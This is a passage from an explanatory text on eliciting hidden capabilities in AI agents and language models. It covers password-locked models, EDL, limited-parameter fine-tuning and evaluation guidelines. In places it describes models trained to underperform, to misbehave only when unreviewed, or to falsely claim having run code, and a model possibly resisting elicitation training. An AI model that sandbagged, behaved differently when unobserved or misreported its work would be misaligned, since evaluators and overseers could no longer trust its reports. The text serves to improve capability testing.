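The model's score with the password measures what its network can do, but an ordinary test would show only its score without the password. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems with the password and 10% without it. If fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 50%, it has closed four-fifths of a known 50-point gap. In XLand, by contrast, the only ceiling available was the maximum possible reward.

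Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability. In a test of translation from French, for example, the prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. A password meets this standard because a short string of characters contains no information about how to write a program.

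### One demonstration was often enough

The researchers locked models on four realistic tasks: programming, mathematics, explaining a bug in code, and answering multiple-choice academic questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password.

On every task except the multiple-choice questions, 4 demonstrations worked nearly as well as 512, and a single one often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked program can't contain the knowledge needed to solve hundreds of unrelated problems, so even a tester who didn't know how the model was made could infer that most of the skill was already there.

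The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, but the answers contained far too little information to teach a model biology and law. The answer to a question with four options carries at most 2 bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits, the equivalent of 75 characters of text. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of an elicitation budget unless testers also consider how much information each example contains.

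Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and this usually worked even when each area had its own password. Such transfer is one of the expected signs of a complete latent skill, and these models certainly had one.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama but did not reach their own ceiling, however many examples they got. They also fell well short at explaining mistakes in code, even with good reference explanations. When the demonstrations came from the capable model that the locked one had learned from, the locked models always came very close to the ceiling, so the shortfall came from the demonstrations, not from a missing skill. This is a problem for anyone testing a model that may be better than its testers,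 because nobody can then write demonstrations as good as its best work.

### Recovering a skill with rewards

Training with rewards is closer to how game agents learn. In one such method, expert iteration, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes.

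Reinforcement learning worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a small model whose answers were so bad that they rarely earned a reward. In another test, the researchers locked models to produce random text unless they saw the password, and reinforcement learning recovered nothing. The skill was in the weights in every case, so reinforcement learning fell short because it found too few good answers to reward.

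With these language models, researchers can type the password to confirm that a failed reinforcement learning run missed a skill, which we could only suspect with game agents.

### Skills that are harder to recover

A planted skill may be unusually easy to recover, because the model has practiced the task recently and directly, and the lock may be a thin layer over its normal behavior. Some evidence suggests this: even fine-tuning on the small model's own poor answers slightly raised the locked model's score in two of the four tasks.

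Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether it matters how the lock was made by training small networks to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. The networks were trained to leave the digits unchanged for 16 of the 32 functions unless given the password. Some networks learned all the functions first and the lock afterwards, while others learned both together from the start. Those that learned both together took two to four times as much data to unlock, though the amount was still small.

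*The Elicitation Game* describes a tougher kind of model. Its designers adapted circuit-breaking, a training technique that disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to produce unwanted output. They then compared several ways of recovering the hidden skill:

| Task and model | What recovered the skill |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, either kind of model | Prompting worked, but steering did not |
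| Writing code, circuit-broken model | Only fine-tuning worked |

Steering means adding to or subtracting from a network's internal activity, as researchers did with the maze agent's cheese vector. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it. A tester who tried only prompts on the circuit-broken model would have judged its multiple-choice skill correctly but misjudged its programming. A method's success on one task therefore gives little reason to conclude that a skill is missing when the method fails on another.

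A model can also have a hidden skill that nobody planted. Park and colleagues trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training images. Well before the ordinary request worked, the researchers could get the models to draw small blue circles by changing their internal representations. The models had learned to draw them before learning to do so on request. These were toy models with images only 32 pixels wide, but the order of events resembles the best explanation of the XLand agent's progress in Make Follow Easy.

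Password-locked models are most useful for measuring how often a method misses an existing skill. Detecting the opposite error, where testers mistake a skill created by fine-tuning for an old one, requires a different kind of test.

### How few parameters are enough?

Letting only a few parameters change makes it harder to teach a model a new skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the performance gap between an original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the gap.

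Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold only 3,200 bits, as much as 400 characters of text. The result is more impressive because the parameters were chosen at random, not by searching for ones that happened to control the skill.

However, tuning 100 random parameters closes half the gap only in the best case. Some of the gap may have little to do with ability, because an untuned model can lose points by giving a correct answer in the wrong form. The remaining half could be new skill, or old skill that tuning 100 random parameters can't bring out.

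*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* compares models of different sizes. Fine-tuning on 29 worked examples of reasoning restored substantial reasoning performance in a model with 32 billion parameters. In versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the same examples improved reasoning only slightly or made it worse, although these versions got better at predicting similar text. If 29 examples were enough to teach reasoning from nothing, the smaller models should have benefited more. The smaller models are also fairer controls than an untrained network. However, larger models may learn faster from the same examples, so this comparison alone does not settle whether fine-tuning revealed the skill or taught it.

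### Counting the bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much useful information a model absorbs in fine-tuning. Before training on each example, the model assigns a probability $p$ to the correct answer. The answer then takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, which is 0 bits at a probability of 100%, 1 bit at 50% and about 6.6 bits at 1%. The model then trains on the example and moves on to the next.

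Excess description length, or EDL, is the total cost of the training answers minus what the same number of new answers would cost after training:

$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i) \; - \; n \, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$th question, $y_i$ is its answer, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the weights just before the model trains on that example, and $\theta^*$ is the final weights. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average code length, in bits, of answers the model has not trained on. Each example counts towards the sum only the first time it is used in training, even if training goes over the examples many times.

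Subtracting the second term removes whatever the model failed to learn. If the answers were coin flips, each would take 1 bit to encode during training, and new ones would still take 1 bit afterwards, so the EDL would be 0 however long the training lasted.

A task with 100 invented words, each with a correct label of yes or no, illustrates the difference between revealing a skill and teaching it. Model A has already learned all the correct labels, but it has also learned a second list with every label reversed, and it gives the two lists equal weight. Model B has never seen the words. Before fine-tuning, both models give every label a 50% chance, so no zero-shot test can distinguish them.

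One example is enough for model A to settle on the correct list. It costs 1 bit, and all later answers are free. Model B has to learn each word separately. After $k$ different words it has paid $k$ bits, but a new test word still costs it an average of $1 - k/100$ bits, because it has yet to learn the rest. Its EDL is therefore

$k - k\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{100}\right) = \dfrac{k^2}{100}$

| Words in training | EDL of A (bits) | Accuracy of A | EDL of B (bits) | Accuracy of B |
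|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 55% |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 25 | 75% |
| 100 | 1 | 100% | 100 | 100% |

Model B needs 100 times as much information as model A to reach the same accuracy. After 10 words, however, both models have absorbed 1 bit, so a low EDL does not by itself indicate a latent skill. Testers have to compare the EDL with how much the model has improved.

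As the training set grows, the EDL per example also falls from 1 bit to 0.01 for A but rises from 0.01 to 1 for B. Donoway and colleagues expect the same pattern in real models. They expect each further example to add less when fine-tuning reveals a skill, but when it teaches one, there may be a phase in which each example adds more, because the model can generalize only once it has enough of the pieces.

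A model can also fall between the two. Suppose model C already knows that the 100 words form 20 groups and that every word in a group has the same label, but doesn't know the labels. It needs one example per group, or 20 bits. An agent that has the parts of a skill but has not combined them is in a similar position, so EDL is better for measuring how much of a skill was taught than for classifying the whole skill as revealed or taught.

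*Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments with EDL on several families of language models, on tasks including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Revealing a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Often, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its best performance.

The most convincing evidence comes from changing what a model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues summarize experiments in which researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, then measured how much information it needed to learn a task that used the skill. Teaching the skill first cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the EDL pattern changed from the one seen when training teaches a skill to the one seen when it reveals a skill. Because the researchers controlled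 whether the model already had the skill, these experiments test the measure both when the skill is present and when it is absent, which password-locked models alone don't do.

EDL depends on the training method, so a badly chosen learning rate can make a skill the model already has look as if it takes a lot of information to learn. A model that has to learn an answer format will also absorb a lot of information early in training that has nothing to do with the skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. EDL measures only how much a model's predictions improve, not how the model makes them.

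### Hidden tendencies

Some hidden properties of a model are tendencies rather than abilities. Almost any chatbot can write an angry message if a novelist asks for one, but few do it unprompted. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues ask whether fine-tuning can detect tendencies that ordinary prompts do not bring out.

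They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a behavior, but let only a random fraction $p$ of the adjustable parameters change. They then compare the strength of the behavior, as graded by another model, with its strength after unrestricted fine-tuning:

$R = \dfrac{\text{score with a fraction } p \text{ trained}}{\text{score with all trained}}$

Kane and colleagues' main realistic case is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it had not. In the same search, about a million attempts to make it lash out at the user and about 920,000 to make it recommend hard drugs all failed. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately on each behavior using LoRA, which trains a set of added weights called an adapter.

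With 5% of the adapter's parameters trained, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both lashing out and recommending drugs. Lashing out first appeared with 10% of the parameters trained, and recommending drugs with 15%. Before fine-tuning, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on each of the three behaviors, so an ordinary test would have missed the difference between them.

Training every parameter removes the contrast. This is true of $R$ by definition, because the score is then divided by itself, but the unadjusted scores follow the same pattern. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers, and five matching models to behave well in all conditions. For most of the behaviors, the two kinds of model differed most when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change. Neither kind learned anything when too few parameters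 could change, and both learned the behavior when too many could.

$R$ can be misleading when a model already shows the behavior before fine-tuning, because it doesn't account for the starting score. Another model, Gemma3-27b-it, tends to express distress when it struggles with a puzzle. Its distress score was 15 before fine-tuning, 35 with 5% of the adapter trained and 39 with all of it trained. That gives an $R$ of about 0.89, but $R$ would have been 0.38 with no fine-tuning at all. Measured from the starting score, limited training produced 20 of the 24 points gained by full training, or about 83%, which is still a strong result.

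The controls for Gemma also show why this is a poor test of ability. One control behavior was answering English questions in modern Greek, and $R$ for it was 0.00 with 5% of the adapter trained. After slightly more training, Gemma did answer in Greek, and 450 examples could hardly have taught it the language. The 0.00 therefore reflected no tendency to answer English questions in Greek, rather than an inability to write it.

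The method can also miss tendencies. One of the five models had learned to stop partway through long tasks, but this behavior was hard to bring out when only 5% of the model's parameters could change. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a tendency or finds one that is not there. Testers also need to have a particular behavior in mind.

### Old skills in new combinations

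Researchers can also use language-model agents to study what reinforcement learning changes. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use a computer by typing commands. It distinguishes skills, such as installing a package or running a set of tests, from behaviors that span several steps, such as checking the result before declaring a task finished.

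An agent with 8 billion parameters, already trained on recorded examples, attempted 589 tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Another model marked which of 60 skills appeared in each attempt. Skills that tended to appear together before reinforcement learning still did so afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two patterns. But the agent often no longer used similar skills on tasks where it had done so before, and the correlation there was only 0.27. The agent seemed to use much the same set of skills but assign them to tasks differently.

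The agent's behaviors also predicted success better than the skills present did. A simple statistical model that used 12 features of the agent's behavior ranked a solved attempt above an unsolved one 64% of the time before reinforcement learning and 74% afterwards. A model that used the skills present did so about 55% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

This evidence is suggestive, and Yao and colleagues say only that it is consistent with their explanation. A fixed list of 60 skills misses any new skill not on it, and marking a skill as present does not show whether the agent used it well. Some of the reshuffling could also be chance, because an agent may solve the same task differently on two attempts. Comparing two runs of the unchanged agent would provide a baseline for the 0.27.

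Two further experiments make the explanation more plausible. In one, reinforcement learning used only debugging and system administration tasks, yet success on held-out data-processing tasks rose from 29.2% to 47.7%. If training had mainly taught skills specific to debugging, success on data processing should have risen little.

The other experiment compared two versions of the agent, each trained on about 13,600 recorded examples, one from a narrow range of tasks and the other from a wide range. Their average scores were similar before reinforcement learning, but afterwards the version trained on the wider range scored much higher. The initial scores didn't show how much each version could gain from the same further training.

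### What this means for XLand

In XLand's fine-tuning experiment, every weight could change over 100 million steps. Each step's reward was either 0 or 1, so the rewards alone could have carried up to 100 million bits, whereas 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200. The true amount was surely much smaller, since rewards at neighboring steps are usually the same, but the training budget did not rule out teaching the agent a new skill.

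Kane and colleagues' results suggest that a better design would limit how many weights can change and compare the agent with another trained agent. For Make Follow Easy, the control could again be an agent trained without any goals about its opponent. Researchers could fine-tune both agents on the level several times, letting a larger fraction of their weights change each time. If the original agent learned to lead its follower with 5% of its weights and the control needed half, the original's training had contributed something specific to that task. Restricted training could still fail because the agent never found a reward, so researchers would also have to check that both agents sometimes scored by chance.

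EDL is harder to apply to reinforcement learning because it requires a fixed set of correct answers. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own experience and learns from rewards that don't identify the right action. Donoway and colleagues limit their analysis to supervised fine-tuning and write that extending it to reinforcement learning needs further development.

Researchers could partly avoid the problem by recording the fine-tuned XLand agent on many variations of Make Follow Easy, then training the original agent to predict the recorded actions. The EDL would measure how much information the original agent needed to reproduce the solution, and they could measure the control agent the same way for comparison. The EDL would not account for the training needed to discover the solution, which may have taken most of the 100 million steps.

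The searches on frozen policies in behavioral foundation models already have a tight limit of this kind. Even at 32 bits per number, a vector of 256 numbers holds at most 8,192 bits, which leaves little room to encode a new way of walking.

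## Must every capability assessment include elicitation?

People who know of such cases often conclude that any assessment of an agent's abilities should include a serious attempt to bring them out. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some agents that fail a task zero-shot succeed after cheap elicitation.
2. The best explanation is that these agents already had much of the competence.
3. Someone could elicit that competence after the assessment.
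4. An assessment without elicitation can therefore understate what an agent can do.

There is good evidence that elicitation can reveal hidden skills with little effort. The Kinetix car jumped its gap in about one attempt in 20, a search lasting 20 episodes greatly improved the humanoid, and a single demonstration often unlocked a password-locked model. In those cases the agent very probably had the skill already, because its weights stayed fixed or the demonstration contained too little information to teach it. XLand is a weaker example, since every weight could change over 100 million steps. A low score can also be accurate, as it probably was for the gridworld agents that didn't know the way to objects they had passed. The first three cases are still enough to support the argument, because it depends only on some agents having hidden skills.

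Whether a skill was latent may not matter for judging risk. If a buyer can get a household robot to pick locks with an afternoon of training, the risk to the neighbors is the same whether the training revealed the skill or taught it. The elicitation guidelines from METR (2024), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, therefore aim for a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work. The distinction matters more when nobody is trying to bring the skill out, because a latent skill could appear when a user happens to word a request differently, while a skill that takes an afternoon of training will not.

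Testers need elicitation mainly when they want to claim that an agent can't do something. Suppose a company will not release an agent that solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks. If the agent solves 60% zero-shot, it is already over the limit, and elicitation can't change the decision. If it solves 20%, the company can't yet conclude that it is under the limit, because a better prompt might raise its score to 60%.

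### Is the fine-tuned agent a different agent?

If an agent succeeds after fine-tuning, testers can claim that the original agent can do the task after a certain amount of further training. This claim is about the original agent, so it holds even if one objects that the fine-tuned network is a new agent. The objection doesn't apply to methods that leave the weights unchanged.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, treats the change in weights as an advantage because fine-tuning can expose things that no behavioral test of the unchanged model can, such as a locked skill that none of the testers' prompts unlock.

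The objection does have merit when testers combine results from several versions of an agent. A robot fine-tuned to pick locks might forget how to climb stairs. If the testers credit it with the original's climbing and the new version's lock-picking, they describe a robot with both skills when neither version has both. *What Lies Beyond Perception* assumes that raising an agent's elicitation budget only adds to the distinctions it can make. Plain fine-tuning in NetHack erased most of the agent's skill, which suggests that this assumption can be false for a single network. The assumption is safer if a larger budget includes the option to return to an earlier version.

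METR recommends using whichever version of the model and its software performs best, which makes it easy to mistake luck for ability. Suppose ten versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 50%, and testers try each one on 20 tasks. The best of the ten will score about 67% on average. METR's procedure reduces this problem by using one set of tasks to develop the elicitation and another for the final test. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the final test suggests that testers fitted the elicitation too closely to the development tasks.

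### Capable on what budget?

With unlimited training, almost any network could learn almost anything, so "capable" means little until testers state a budget. Let $S(e)$ be an agent's true average score after elicitation method $e$. Its capability on a budget $b$ is then

$C(b) = \max_{\text{cost}(e) \le b} S(e)$

$C(b)$ is the best score anyone could get from the agent with a budget of at most $b$, so $C(0)$ is the zero-shot score. $C(b)$ can't fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every method that a smaller one does. A tester tries only a few of the possible methods, so an elicited score is a lower bound on $C(b)$, apart from luck in the test.

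A sensible elicitation budget depends on who might try to elicit the skill. Redwood Research suggests comparing the testers with the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, so those terrorists probably can't elicit a skill that the team can't. But the same team can't match everyone who might work on a model with public weights. The AI Security Institute likewise considers how much technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power different attackers have. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would have, so a modest budget can matter a great deal.

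Elicitation methods also improve, so an old score can become too low even though the model hasn't changed. A developer that keeps the weights on secure servers can repeat the assessment every few months and restrict access if the score rises. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, so the original assessment has to allow for methods that don't exist yet.

### When nobody outside can fine-tune the agent

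If a company keeps an agent's weights to itself, the agent's behavior as deployed is, for some purposes, more relevant than what it could do after fine-tuning. For example, a warehouse manager choosing a robot wants to know how often it will drop boxes next month. A score that the robot could reach only after retraining would be misleading.

METR gives three reasons to test beyond the model as it stands:

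- Someone may modify it after all, because the developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them or an employee retrains the model.
- Even without access to the weights, users may find prompts and tools that the testers didn't think of. This is more likely if a model has many users.
- Outside evaluators may worry that a developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the assessment while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this harder to get away with.

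The first reason depends on security and the developer's plans, while the second applies to almost any product whose users can write their own instructions. Keeping the weights private therefore prevents outsiders from using some kinds of elicitation, but they may still see better performance than the zero-shot score.

### The same model in two test setups

A recent example involves no fine-tuning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in an adapted one, according to the organizers' results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

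ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups in a report on an earlier version of the model. In the standard setup, the model can write notes and carry them forward through a game. The adapted setup also preserves the model's own reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. The report gives scores and total costs at several levels of reasoning effort:

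| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapted score | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The elicitation gap between the setups was 60 points at medium effort and 36 at maximum effort, so its size depends on a setting that a tester might not think to report. The adapted setup was also much cheaper.

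In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the higher score to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness clearly mattered, but according to ARC Prize, the adapted version gave the model its own earlier reasoning, not hints about the games. In that respect, the standard setup is like testing AdA with part of its memory wiped between attempts.

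Testing a weaker model with the same features helps to show how much the harness alone contributes to a score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. But tripling a score gives 100% only if it starts at about 33%, and OpenAI described Sol's original scores as low. The settings were evidently not enough to make any model nearly perfect, so the later model must have contributed too.

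Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are valid. The standard setup treats every company's model the same way, which is useful for comparing models. The adapted score is better evidence of what someone could get from GPT-6.2 Astra, though a product that discards the model's reasoning after every step would probably perform more like the standard setup.

### Cost and lower bounds

Elicitation usually costs money, although it saved some on ARC-AGI-3. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) accepts that bringing out a leading model's best performance is expensive, but argues that testers need large samples only to measure average performance. A few successful runs may be enough to show that an agent can do something. With so few runs, testers can also step in when something irrelevant gets in the way, such as a CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to block bots) or a server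 failure.

Small samples are much less useful for showing that an agent can't do something. An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

To save effort, METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. If a bug cuts off the task instructions, testers can fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Other problems are easy to fix for one task but may cause trouble elsewhere, as when a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of time. Testers may patch these too, or look for a general fix on the development tasks. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, testers try to improve it on the development tasks, but such failures in the final test still count against it.

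This is a practical way to estimate what further elicitation would achieve without doing all of it. But METR had not yet done a full evaluation this way, and described its recommendations as informed guesses. Some failures that look like real limitations may be easy to remove. The XLand agent's complete failure to lead its follower had no obvious fix, but half an hour of fine-tuning removed it.

However much testers spend, the elicited score is still a lower bound unless they have a reason to think that little more is possible. Redwood Research sets out what they would need to show to treat it as an upper bound. When the method is fine-tuning, they need to show that:

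- whatever makes the model underperform on the test tasks also affects it on the training tasks
- the training signal penalizes this underperformance
- training then removes it, or leaves so little that a safety margin can cover the rest

All of these methods can fail for ordinary reasons. If testers use five tasks for training and five for testing, a weakness might affect only one of the test tasks, so training would never correct it. Human demonstrations can teach a worse strategy than the model would find on its own. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring program about eight times as often as the human experts did, so copying the experts might have made the agents worse. Testers may also be unable to afford enough demonstrations, and a game agent may never reach the reward. A model might also not cooperate with training meant to bring out a skill.

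Tests on planted skills can help to set the safety margin. Suppose a method has always recovered at least a fraction $f$ of the gap between a model's ordinary score and its known ceiling. If the model under assessment scores $S_0$ zero-shot and $S_e$ after elicitation, an estimate of its ceiling is

$U = S_0 + \dfrac{S_e - S_0}{f}$

With a zero-shot score of 10%, an elicited score of 20% and $f = 0.5$, the estimate is 30%. This estimate is reliable only if the new skill is about as easy to recover as the planted ones. It is least trustworthy when elicitation doesn't raise the score, because $U$ then equals the zero-shot score whatever the value of $f$.

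Redwood Research points out two limits of such checks. Researchers built the planted models to underperform, and a model that underperforms for another reason may respond differently. The checks also can't show whether a method would recover abilities above any level researchers have already seen.

### What guidelines and rules require

The AI Security Institute has a checklist for its own elicitation experiments. Its staff establish a baseline, run a pilot study and take care that test answers don't leak into the elicitation. They also record failed attempts, which saves colleagues from repeating them and makes it easier to judge how thorough the search was. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and expects some of its advice on the craft to change.

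Some developers make similar commitments in their safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they will test and restrict dangerous models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these policies. One framework it quotes calls for fine-tuning, better prompts, tools or teams of agents, with resources scaled to those of the people who might misuse the model. That framework scored 75% for justifying that its elicitation would match those people's efforts. The graders wanted to know what resources the developer assumed such people would have and how much computing the developer would spend on fine-tuning. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether the developer has kept its commitment.

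The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models has the most explicit requirement. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and minimize under-elicitation. Their elicitation must match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model.

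Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is proven to be about as safe as another model or the company can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) recommends giving these evaluators access to the model's internal activity and to the versions with the fewest safety restrictions. This access makes it easier to tell whether a model refused a task or couldn't do it.

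The European Commission notes that the Code's safety and security chapter, which contains this requirement, concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also show in other ways that they comply with the law behind the Code, and the Commission was due to start enforcing that law in August 2026. A small company that sells a game-playing agent or a robot controller would normally be outside this chapter.

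### What academic papers report

Academic researchers have no such obligation, and few describe their elicitation fully. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, first published in May 2026 and revised that September) audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. A language model extracted the details from the abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers.

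| What the paper discloses | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Whether reasoning was on or off, in the abstract | 2.2% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, in the full text | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools, in the full text | 5.6% |
| How the researchers prompted the model, in the full text | 71.9% |
| Every setting that applied to the model, in the full text | 1.18% |

The percentages cover only papers where the setting applied, such as those that tested a model with a reasoning mode. The share of papers with full disclosure rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026, but none of the 705 education papers in this part of the audit provided it.

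Missing details matter more when a paper draws a broad conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. They give the hypothetical example of a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract could not tell that the model was tested without these aids.

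Small handicaps can compound quickly. If each of nine settings preserves 90% of a model's performance and their effects are independent, the model keeps only $0.9^9$, or about 39%, of its performance. Gringras and Salahshoor also constructed a real-world illustration in which nine downgrades reduce a software benchmark score from 80.8% to 9.9%. The 9.9% figure is much less reliable because they estimated six of the steps from other comparisons, and the three they took from direct measurements also involved a switch to an older model.

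The audit measures what researchers reported, and some may have elicited their models carefully without saying so. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. Their figures do show that readers usually can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the testers didn't try hard enough. To fix this, they propose a 13-item checklist that includes the exact model, the date of the test and the settings used.

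### What a report should state

A claim about what an agent can or can't do should come with at least five pieces of information. The table shows how much of this Stooke and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment in XLand provides.

| What to state | XLand fine-tuning experiment |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot score | 39% of the maximum |
| Elicited score | 77% |
| Elicitation budget | 100 million steps per level, with every weight free to change |
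| From-scratch control | 9% |
| Proof that the method can recover a known skill | None reported |

Testers should measure the zero-shot and elicited scores on the same tasks and use different tasks for elicitation. In XLand, by contrast, the agent practiced on the test levels. Testers should also report both scores, because a reader who plans to use the agent unchanged needs the zero-shot score.

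A single number is rarely enough to describe the elicitation budget. A useful description covers the data, attempts and computing used, how many weights could change, and how many methods the testers tried before choosing the best.

For a language model, the control should be a smaller or older model, because an untrained model would still produce gibberish after four examples. METR recommends running the whole procedure on a well-understood reference model to check that it scores about as expected. This can also expose faults in the tasks.

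Testers should show that their elicitation method can recover a skill similar to the one in question, either one they planted or one the agent has already shown. Without this check, a report that elicitation failed should carry little weight.

METR would also have the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would then try to improve it.
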